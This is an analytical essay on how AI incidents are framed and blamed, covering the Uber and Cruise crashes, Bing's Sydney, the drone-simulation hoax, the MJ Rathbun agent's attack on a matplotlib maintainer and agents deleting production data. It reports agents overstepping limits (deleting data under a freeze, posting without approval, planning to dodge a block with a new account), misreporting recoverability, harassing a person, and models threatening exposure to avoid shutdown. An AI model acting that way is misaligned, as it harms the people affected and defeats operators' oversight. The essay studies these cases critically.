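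The details make Vasquez's lapse look much less surprising. She had driven the same route 73 times without trouble. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that she spent 34% of the trip looking at her phone. Uber had cameras on its drivers but rarely checked the footage, and it had recently cut the crew from two people to one.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent, but Uber had designed it to leave braking to the driver when hard braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Uber had also disabled the carmaker's collision warning and emergency braking during tests.

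So the public was right about the driver and partly right about the car, but the organisation that had put them together got less attention. AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster, put the distracted driver in its headline, although the article also listed Uber's and the state's failings. The NTSB made six recommendations, none about the conduct of individual drivers. It asked the federal road-safety regulator to require safety reports from companies testing such cars and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish building its safety management system.

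The board can't enforce its recommendations. Arizona had acted against Uber within days, but the board found that the state still had no application process 20 months later. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB is still the usual model for people who want proper investigations of AI incidents. It finds causes and recommends changes, and its rules forbid it to assign blame. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were all parties to the investigation. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so a company that cooperates has less reason to fear that the report will make it lose a lawsuit. But these investigations are slow, and by the time this one ended in November 2019, most people had long since formed a view.

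### Bing's "Sydney", February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, behaved oddly in some long conversations. It told a reporter at The Verge that it had spied on its developers through their webcams, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other, as *Bing Unbound* recounts.

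Some people found this funny. On 15 February, Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" yet. Roose, however, wrote that the conversation had left him unable to sleep, according to GeekWire.

The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful answers, partly because very long chats confused the model. Microsoft also told Fortune (2023) that it had already updated the service several times in response to users. On 17 February, the day after the column, it limited conversations to 5 turns (each a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day.

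The limit affected few users, by Microsoft's own figures. The vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Some users still disliked the limit, and after complaints on social media Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Within a few months it had risen to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

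Nobody outside Microsoft investigated. The transcripts are good evidence only of what the chatbot wrote. The webcam story, for example, shows only that the model could produce such a claim, and the same is true of the "confession" that Crane got from his coding agent. Microsoft's explanation fits the longest conversations, but it accounts better for when the behaviour appeared than for why a search assistant would declare its love for a user.

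### The drone that killed its operator, May and June 2023

The simulated drone story began at a London conference in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a person's approval for each strike. In his account, the drone killed the person when they refused. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the person's orders.

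The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, described the talk in three paragraphs of a summary published on 26 May. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* found that few people noticed the summary until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it, many without mentioning that the event was supposed to be a simulation. The next day Vice published the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue", and the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4.

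The simulation never happened. An Air Force spokesperson denied the story almost immediately, and on 2 June the society added a note saying that Hamilton had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes him as adding that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

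The press doesn't deserve all the blame. The spokesperson said that people had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context, but the society's summary quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to read as describing a thought experiment in any context. His own explanation, that he misspoke, is more convincing. Outsiders couldn't verify either explanation. Full Fact said that it had no way to check which simulations the Air Force had run, and Channel 4 concluded that the only source for the event had withdrawn his claim.

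The correction came within about a day of the first big headlines, and many early articles already included the denial. Vice changed its headline, but Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* found Instagram posts still sharing the original version. On Slashdot's *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator* (2023), one reader commented that a denial was exactly what they would expect, so the correction may have made the story more believable to that reader. A few weeks later, Sandboxx judged that people had mostly ignored the correction. This is plausible, but Sandboxx gave no figures.

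No rule or product change seems to have followed.

### The Cruise robotaxi, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the next lane, and fled. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The first reports were mostly about the driver who had fled. Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard, and the video it showed them ended before the dragging. Some San Franciscans already disliked the robotaxis, and protesters had disabled some that summer by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Anger at the company grew sharply when the dragging became public three weeks later.

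The dragging became public because of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. It said that the vehicles were not safe for the public, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that the company's testing posed an unreasonable risk. The DMV also said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging when they met the day after the crash, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

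Both accounts could be nearly right. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm reported that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, even though the company knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

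In a separate technical failure, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of where the woman was, according to engineers who worked on the company's inquiry. It therefore pulled over, as it would after a minor bump, when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change this behaviour. Its chief executive resigned the same month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

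Fixing the decision to pull over with a software update would not restore the DMV's trust. The DMV might have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone, and it did not say in its order which ground mattered most.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What changed first | Who could examine the records |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft withdrew it within a day | Microsoft |
| Facebook's chatbots | Nothing after the alarm | Anyone, since the paper and code were public |
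| Uber in Tempe | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days | The NTSB, which reported after 20 months |
| Bing's Sydney | Microsoft limited chats the day after Roose's column | Microsoft |
| Simulated drone | Nothing | Nobody, since there was no simulation |
| Cruise | California suspended permits after 22 days | Regulators and a law firm that Cruise hired |

Only the two car companies lost permission to operate, and only their cars injured anyone. This may be because injuries lead to regulation, while embarrassment leads to product limits. It could also be because the cars were on public roads, where a state could order them to stop, while Microsoft needed nobody's permission to release a chatbot. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

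The penalties were also not proportional to the harm. Uber's car killed someone, but the company was testing again in Pittsburgh by the end of the year. Cruise's car did not start the accident and the victim survived, but Cruise never got its driverless service back. Cruise's conduct toward regulators is probably a large part of the reason, though it also had more to lose because it was running a taxi service, while Uber was only running tests.

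The Facebook researchers had published everything, but this made little difference for the first few days because hardly anyone repeating the story had read the paper. An official investigation at least produces an account that people can't easily dismiss as a company defending itself, but no body like the NTSB exists for AI agents. METR came closest with its study of the Hugging Face breach, but it is a private organisation and can't compel a company to hand over its logs.

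## How did an AI agent's attack on a software volunteer become a world story?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a long attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, after he turned down code it had offered. No official body investigated. Shambaugh did most of the investigating himself, on his blog, while news outlets in several countries were already reporting the story.

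### The refusal and the attack

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the maintainers had started to see agents working entirely on their own only in the previous few weeks.

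On Tuesday 10 February, the agent submitted a small change to matplotlib through GitHub, the website where the maintainers manage the code. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent, for a claimed gain of 36% on small benchmarks. Shambaugh closed the request within 40 minutes, according to Moth's *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*.

Shambaugh rejected the agent's code for two reasons. Matplotlib requires a person to show that they understand any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh explained in his second post that writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. He did it so that a new volunteer could learn, and he thought that effort was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

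Early one Wednesday, Shambaugh woke up to a 1,100-word post about himself, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code*. In the post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent used his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and included personal information from elsewhere on the web. It also invented some details. Willison (2026) reports that the agent linked to the post in the GitHub discussion and told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder". In another post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that a contributor's history can be used against them.

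### How the story spread

Shambaugh began drafting a reply on the day of the attack, hoping to give his own account before people accepted the agent's version. He published the reply on Thursday 12 February. In it, he called the attack the first of its kind, wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", and asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked.

That same day, readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were arguing about whether the agent had acted alone. By then the agent had apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects. Within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent.

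The GitHub discussion drew so much attention that the maintainers locked it, according to *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, a report by the Indian outlet NDTV. The Wall Street Journal ran its story under the headline "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled". A few months later, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, in the actuaries' magazine Actuarial Review, called the case a "global phenomenon".

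People also told the story with more certainty as it spread. In the summary at the top of his first post, Shambaugh stated as fact that the agent had acted autonomously. Further down, he wrote only that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to do this. People passed on the summary. The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted it in full a week later in *Malicious AI* (2026), adding only the word "Interesting". The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that the agent had researched and published the attack independently. Shambaugh put nearly the same summary above each of his later posts, including the one in which he estimated only a 75% chance that the agent had acted autonomously.

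The summary also mentioned blackmail, which overstates the facts. A blackmailer threatens to publish something unless the victim gives in, but the agent published straight away and never offered to keep quiet. Shambaugh was thinking of tests at Anthropic in which models had threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down, and both cases involve pressure on a person who stands in the way. But an angry post is much less alarming than a threat, and many readers will have learned of the case through a summary that mentioned both.

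### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On Friday 13 February Ars Technica published its own report, Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*. Shambaugh read it and found quotations attributed to him that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate claims about people could become part of a "persistent public record".

Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars, took full responsibility. According to Techdirt, he had tried to use Claude to pull useful quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but the blog blocks AI tools and Claude returned an error. He then tried ChatGPT, which made some up. He was ill with a high fever and did not check them. Ars took the article down. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published on Sunday, called the quotations a serious failure of the site's standards and said that a review of recent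 work had found no others. Ars dismissed Edwards at the end of the month, according to Daring Fireball (2026).

When Ars retracted the article, it replaced the text with a notice saying only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh complained in his third post that some people took this to mean the attack was in doubt, and he asked Ars to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction. The vague notice probably did more damage than the invented quotations, which were close to what Shambaugh really thought.

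Other coverage contained smaller errors. Ars dated the code change to Monday. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, implied that Shambaugh had rejected it on Wednesday. Shambaugh noticed that chatbots often stopped responding when he asked about the case, and he attributed this to safety filters reacting to a sensitive subject. Two of his readers offered a more mundane explanation for Claude's refusals. People had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Claude stop responding, so Claude probably stopped when it looked up the case there.

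### Who believed what

Shambaugh estimated, from impression rather than a count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He saw this mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where people had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. If he is right, many readers believed whichever side they saw first.

On Hacker News, one of the agent's defenders called the refusal "systemic discrimination" and asked others to replace "AI" with any other group and see how it sounded. Several people found the comparison with human victims offensive. A better reply was that experienced matplotlib maintainers were also supposed to leave beginners' tasks alone, so the restriction was based on the task's purpose. But another reader pointed out that matplotlib's general rule would have kept the agent out whatever the task. Both points seem correct. This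 refusal was reasonable because the task was reserved for beginners, and the argument about whether to judge code by its author is about the general rule. The defender later apologised to Shambaugh for their tone, and told the agent that they sympathised but that its personal attacks had been unnecessary.

Others took the case as a safety warning. A reader of Shambaugh's first post feared that agents would copy major projects and take over development, and agreed that terror was the right response. Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, attributed the case to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance", in which people accept a dangerous practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Willison asked people who run such agents not to let them make attacks like this. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, was more interested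 in the flood of poor AI-written code that volunteers have to read than in rogue behaviour.

The doubters mostly accepted that a machine had written the text, but they doubted that it had done so without being asked. One Hacker News reader offered a two-sentence prompt that would produce the same kind of complaint. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found templates on the agent's site, with blanks for the day's key insight, and concluded that the agent seemed to have been told to write as if every bug fix had taught it something. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had been full of people posing as agents. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg had the same worry in ma.tt's *Misaligned PRs* (2026), although he thought a comment he quoted from a bot looked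 real.

Some of the scepticism was about motives. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argued that AI safety researchers need to find danger, because a finding that AI is ordinary computing infrastructure would not make the front page. This may explain why some people were keen to retell the story, but it has little bearing on whether the story was true, since Shambaugh was a chart-library volunteer whom the agent had picked out by name. A reader of Schneier's blog made the most useful objection, that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

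### What the later evidence adds

Shambaugh had asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the activity data from GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reported that the agent had worked without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into that period.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's fourth post gives the operator's account of the set-up. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to look for bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work, and to schedule all of this itself.

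After that, the operator said, they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent told them about the bad reaction, they replied "you should act more professional". The operator's statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials before and after that clause suggest that they left out a "not".

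They also published SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that set the agent's personality. In plain English, it tells the agent that it is a "scientific programming God" and that it should have strong opinions, champion free speech, not back down when it is right, and not let anyone bully it. It also says "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave often need elaborate tricks to get past its safeguards, and he found none here.

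He then gave odds for three explanations:

- **The agent acted on its own: 75%.** The agent researched and wrote too fast for a person, and its style differs from the operator's, who makes spelling mistakes. The personality file fits the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral.
- **The operator directed or approved the attack: 20%.** The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have made up the whole statement, including the file. They could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention, and the cryptocurrency gave someone a chance to profit, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists of creating it.
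- **A person posed as an AI: 5%.** No agent had done anything like this before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence that a person didn't type everything, because people have to sleep. But they are almost no evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, since an operator could do that in a few seconds and the agent would leave the same record. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted alone at 75 to 20, or nearly 4 to 1, but the activity record can provide hardly any support for that estimate.

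Any support has to come from the remaining evidence, much of which depends on the operator. The file in the operator's statement matches the version on the agent's blog, except that the blog version lacks the last few lines. However, the operator could upload to that blog. Shambaugh also cites comments in which the agent wrote that it got corrective guidance only after the incident. In one of them the agent also wrote that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh had earlier called that comment confused and advised against relying on it. The apology doesn't settle whether the operator ordered the attack, since an operator who had done so might well order an apology once it went badly.

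The operator's admission of neglect is better evidence that the agent acted on its own, since someone inventing a cover story might have chosen a less embarrassing one. But neglect is still easier to admit than harassment. The agent's full logs could have settled the question, but according to longform.social, the operator deleted the agent's machines when shutting it down, so nobody can recover the logs. Autonomy still looks like the best guess, though a 50% estimate would also be consistent with the public record.

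Shambaugh also described two ways the agent could have acted autonomously. The operator may have written a combative file and then paid little attention. Or the agent's personality may have drifted, because OpenClaw's default file invites an agent to rewrite its own personality as it learns. Some lines look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", and others read like AI text. The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator and the agent each added some of the lines.

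### For which rules does autonomy matter?

Shambaugh called for new rules before he knew any of this. In his third post, he wanted AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, operators to be liable for what their agents do, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. In his fourth, he argued that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters to safety researchers but changes little for everyone else, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce, hard to trace and effective regardless.

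The word "effective" is the weakest part of his claim, since his first post called the attack ineffectual and by the third he thought his reply had worked, at least for now. His stronger point is that the explanations reinforce each other as warnings. If an agent can end up making such an attack by accident, a person can easily cause one on purpose.

He is right about tracing. Whether the operator ordered the attack or ignored it, somebody has to find them before anyone can make them stop or pay damages. Requiring agents to identify themselves as AI would have added little here, because this agent's website already did so, and Shambaugh cited that when he closed the request. Such a rule may also encourage agents to hide. According to a Hacker News reader, the agent wrote in a later post that it could get around a block at another project by resubmitting the code from a different account.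 The account had no link to a person, and only platforms such as GitHub are well placed to require one, since anyone can run OpenClaw without registering. But identity checks would burden the many human volunteers who prefer to use pseudonyms.

Whether the agent acted on its own also matters little for rules about content and contributions. GitHub could remove a defamatory post without knowing who had decided to write it. Matplotlib could apply its rule about human understanding before anyone knew the operator existed.

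The operator's liability depends on which legal rule applies. Under strict liability, operators pay for the harm their agents do, whatever they intended, so a court would not need to know who chose to attack Shambaugh. Under a negligence rule, the court would ask what the operator could have foreseen. Even if the agent chose the attack itself, it would then matter whether the operator wrote "Don't stand down" or the agent added the line, because an operator who wrote it had more warning.

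The argument fails in criminal law. A reader of Shambaugh's first post pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so someone who had only told an agent to contribute code would almost certainly not be guilty of it. It would be hard to defend a law that punished an operator who slept through an attack as severely as one who ordered it.

Whether a safeguard would have prevented the attack also depends on who was behind it. Suppose agents needed their operator's approval to publish anything about a named person. The operator might have stopped the attack if the agent had acted alone, but would have approved it if they had wanted it. The approval step would also have to be compulsory, because this operator had told the agent not to ask. Similarly, a ban on agents editing their own personality files would have helped only if the agent's edits had contributed to the attack.

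Developers would also need different tests depending on whether the operator asked for the attack. If the operator did, the model failed by agreeing to harass someone, and developers can test for that by making similar requests. If nobody asked, they need to test what an agent does when a person rejects its work and its instructions say not to back down. Developers who treated the case as settled would neglect one of these tests, and by Shambaugh's own estimate there is a one-in-four chance that a human asked for the attack or wrote it.

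The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and, by their own account, knew about some of the bad reaction. A duty to stop an agent once its operator learns that it has harmed someone would apply whether or not the operator ordered the harm. It would also take less evidence to enforce, because GitHub's public record shows when people complained and when the agent stopped. But someone would have to be able to reach the operator, and all Shambaugh could do was publish an appeal and wait.

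## Who gets the blame when an agent is called "rogue"?

When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion to Railway on X, the company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Five days after the deletion, Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had done it. His reply on X sounds like an admission that Railway's service had failed, while his statement to ABC starts with the customer's agent. In the same sentence, as Leib quotes it, Cooper also said that the agent had a token with full permissions and used an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. A reader could blame the agent, PocketOS or Railway based on that one sentence.

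The political scientist Robert Entman wrote in his 1993 article *Framing* that a frame makes some aspects of an event more noticeable and can define the problem, identify the cause, convey a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Calling an agent "rogue" identifies it as the cause and implies the judgement that it broke away from people who otherwise had it under control.

### Three frames for one deletion

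Here are Entman's four functions for the PocketOS deletion under three frames that people used at the time.

| | Rogue agent | Careless operator | Defective product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI model did something destructive that its instructions forbade | A company left the key to its live data where an agent could find it | One request could erase a customer's data and make the backups look lost |
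| Cause | The model guessed when it should have asked | Nobody at PocketOS checked what the token allowed | Railway's system had no delay or confirmation, and Cursor's safeguards failed |
| Judgement | The model is not trustworthy enough for this work | PocketOS should have known better | The vendors sold something unsafe |
| Remedy | Developers must test whether models respect limits before release | Operators must restrict their agents' access and keep separate backups | Vendors must build in delays and pay for the damage when they don't |

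All three columns could be true at once, but each would lead to rules for different people. The operator's column would also leave PocketOS to bear its own losses. Even people who agree on the product column can disagree about what the rule should be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

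Crane used the product frame. He demanded that vendors provide confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the data, published promises about recovery, and safeguards stronger than a written instruction to the model. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that defends journalists, put part of the blame on the decision to give an agent access to live systems. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. The agent was working in a test environment and found the token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

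Whether this was careless depends on what Railway offered. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could already choose tokens for a single project or environment, but admitted that the sign-up steps did not make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about environments but right about operations, since none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list is restricted to one kind of action. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment, and might also have been able to delete the data there.

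### Four cases in which people disputed the blame

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the platform "goes rogue".

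Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These remedies treat the deletion as a product failure, which fits the facts better than the explanation that the agent panicked. Lemkin had given the freeze instruction in a chat, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

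By Summer Yue's account, an OpenClaw agent began deleting her email without asking in February 2026 because it had compressed its long record of the conversation and dropped her instruction to confirm first. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Many replies were about Yue because she works in AI safety, and she accepted the blame at once.

She probably blamed the software too little. She chose to connect an agent to her real email after trying it only on a small inbox. But a user can't easily predict which sentence a program will drop when it compresses a conversation, and compression would not have removed a confirmation step kept outside the conversation.

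Harvey (2026), writing in *This Week in AI* about a March 2026 incident at Meta, said that an internal agent "went rogue", posted unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum and set off an alert of the severity used for major outages. The Information, which broke the story, gave a less dramatic account. An employee asked a technical question on the forum, and an engineer had an agent analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours staff without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data.

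Harvey doesn't mention the employee whose action exposed the data. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by checking further. Neither account explains why one employee following bad advice could expose so much data to so many colleagues.

Crane wrote that the PocketOS incident in April 2026 was not a story about "one bad agent", but the headlines mostly presented it as one, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. An AI-generated note in the OECD monitor likewise gives the agent's "autonomous decision" as the direct cause of the harm. Crane contributed to this framing by writing that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative" and by printing its confession well above his list of Railway's failures. He also left the question of Anthropic's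 responsibility for a later post, so his account placed little blame on the company that built the model.

| | The agent | The operator | Makers of the model and tool | Infrastructure provider | Blamed in the viral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted live data during a freeze and misreported the chance of recovery | Lemkin let it work on live data | Replit did not enforce the freeze | Replit again, which kept test and live data together | The agent and Replit |
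| Yue | Deleted email without confirming | Yue moved from a test inbox to her real one | OpenClaw could discard a safety instruction | The email service accepted the deletions as hers | The agent and Yue |
| Meta | Posted wrong advice without approval | One engineer ran the agent and an employee followed its advice | The agent could post without a person's approval | Meta's systems let one change expose the data | The agent |
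| PocketOS | Used a token from an unrelated file and guessed at the effect | PocketOS stored the token and had no recent backup of its own | Cursor's and Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the deletion | Railway deleted at once and issued a very broad token | Cursor and Railway in Crane's post, the agent in headlines |

In every row, the agent did something its operator had not asked for, and a fairly ordinary control would have prevented or limited the harm. People describing the incident could therefore blame either the agent or the lack of controls without making anything up.

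### The nearest human

Meta's statement resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

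One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. Early accounts put much of the blame on the control-room operators, who did not realise that a valve was stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on a panel whose design was misleading. One of its lights showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

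Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, is a more recent example. She was responsible for looking at her phone, but Uber's decisions had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. She was convicted, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

Elish's idea of the crumple zone fits some of the four agent cases better than others. It fits the Meta employee best, since they neither ran the agent nor designed the systems that exposed the data. Yue had more control, although not over the compression that removed her instruction. PocketOS controlled where it kept its tokens and whether it had a second backup, so it is fair to criticise those choices. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was the person closest to the incident but does not fit the idea, because they left the agent running for six days after the attack. A person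 belongs in Elish's category only if they lacked the information or the means to prevent the harm, and establishing that takes an investigation.

### Does human-like language change whom people blame?

Many critics of the word "rogue" assume that describing an AI like a person leads readers to blame the AI more and its makers less. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in the extreme, companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Researchers have tested parts of this claim, with mixed results.

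Describing an AI in strongly human terms can increase the responsibility people assign to it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people who read about an AI "artist" gave the AI more responsibility for a picture than people who read about an artist using an AI tool. That experiment was about credit, and people may treat blame differently. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, some participants read about an AI called Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who could make intentional decisions, while others read about an algorithm. Both groups then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. According to the paper's title, seeing a mind in the AI increases the blame on it. Because the total was fixed, any extra blame on Tony had to come from another party's share, though not necessarily the company's. News reports rarely describe agents in such human terms.

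The closest test of ordinary wording is *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025). In the study, 122 American students read about a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had created a tool by which a recommendation "was generated". The students rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

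The average rating for the company was 72 when the text described the chatbot as an agent and 69 when it described it as an instrument, so the company was rated slightly worse with the human-like wording. The ratings for the chatbot were 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the human-like wording reduced the company's responsibility (p = 0.036). Their statistical model lets the effect of wording vary with a reader's experience of AI, so that result applies to readers at one level of experience, not to the average reader. They also found that readers with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more when the text described it as an agent (p = 0.032).

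The averages are weak evidence too. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the company's rating, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 5 points less blame to 11 points more. The experiment is therefore compatible with a modest benefit to companies, no benefit, or harm.

A much larger experiment found that human-like wording had little effect on whom people held responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited to include human-like wording or to avoid it. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the wordings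 in any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive for the rankings of the user and the AI.

To check that reading could change minds at all, Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these readers had less faith in safety testing and a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. But their rankings of users and developers did not shift either; the data were about five times as likely under no change as under a change for users, and about three times for developers. So the check does not show that the responsibility questions can detect the effect of a text. It may be hard to change whom people hold responsible in general.

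The experiment also differs from the situation that worries critics, because its participants read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents, while someone who reads "rogue agent deletes database" judges the event in the headline. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving people the same report of an agent incident with and without the word "rogue" and asking who should pay.

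Two other studies suggest that the main risk may be to users and victims. One of them, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), found that adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Participants still held the developer causally responsible. If this applies to news reports, a report that never mentions the developer will make the user look more responsible.

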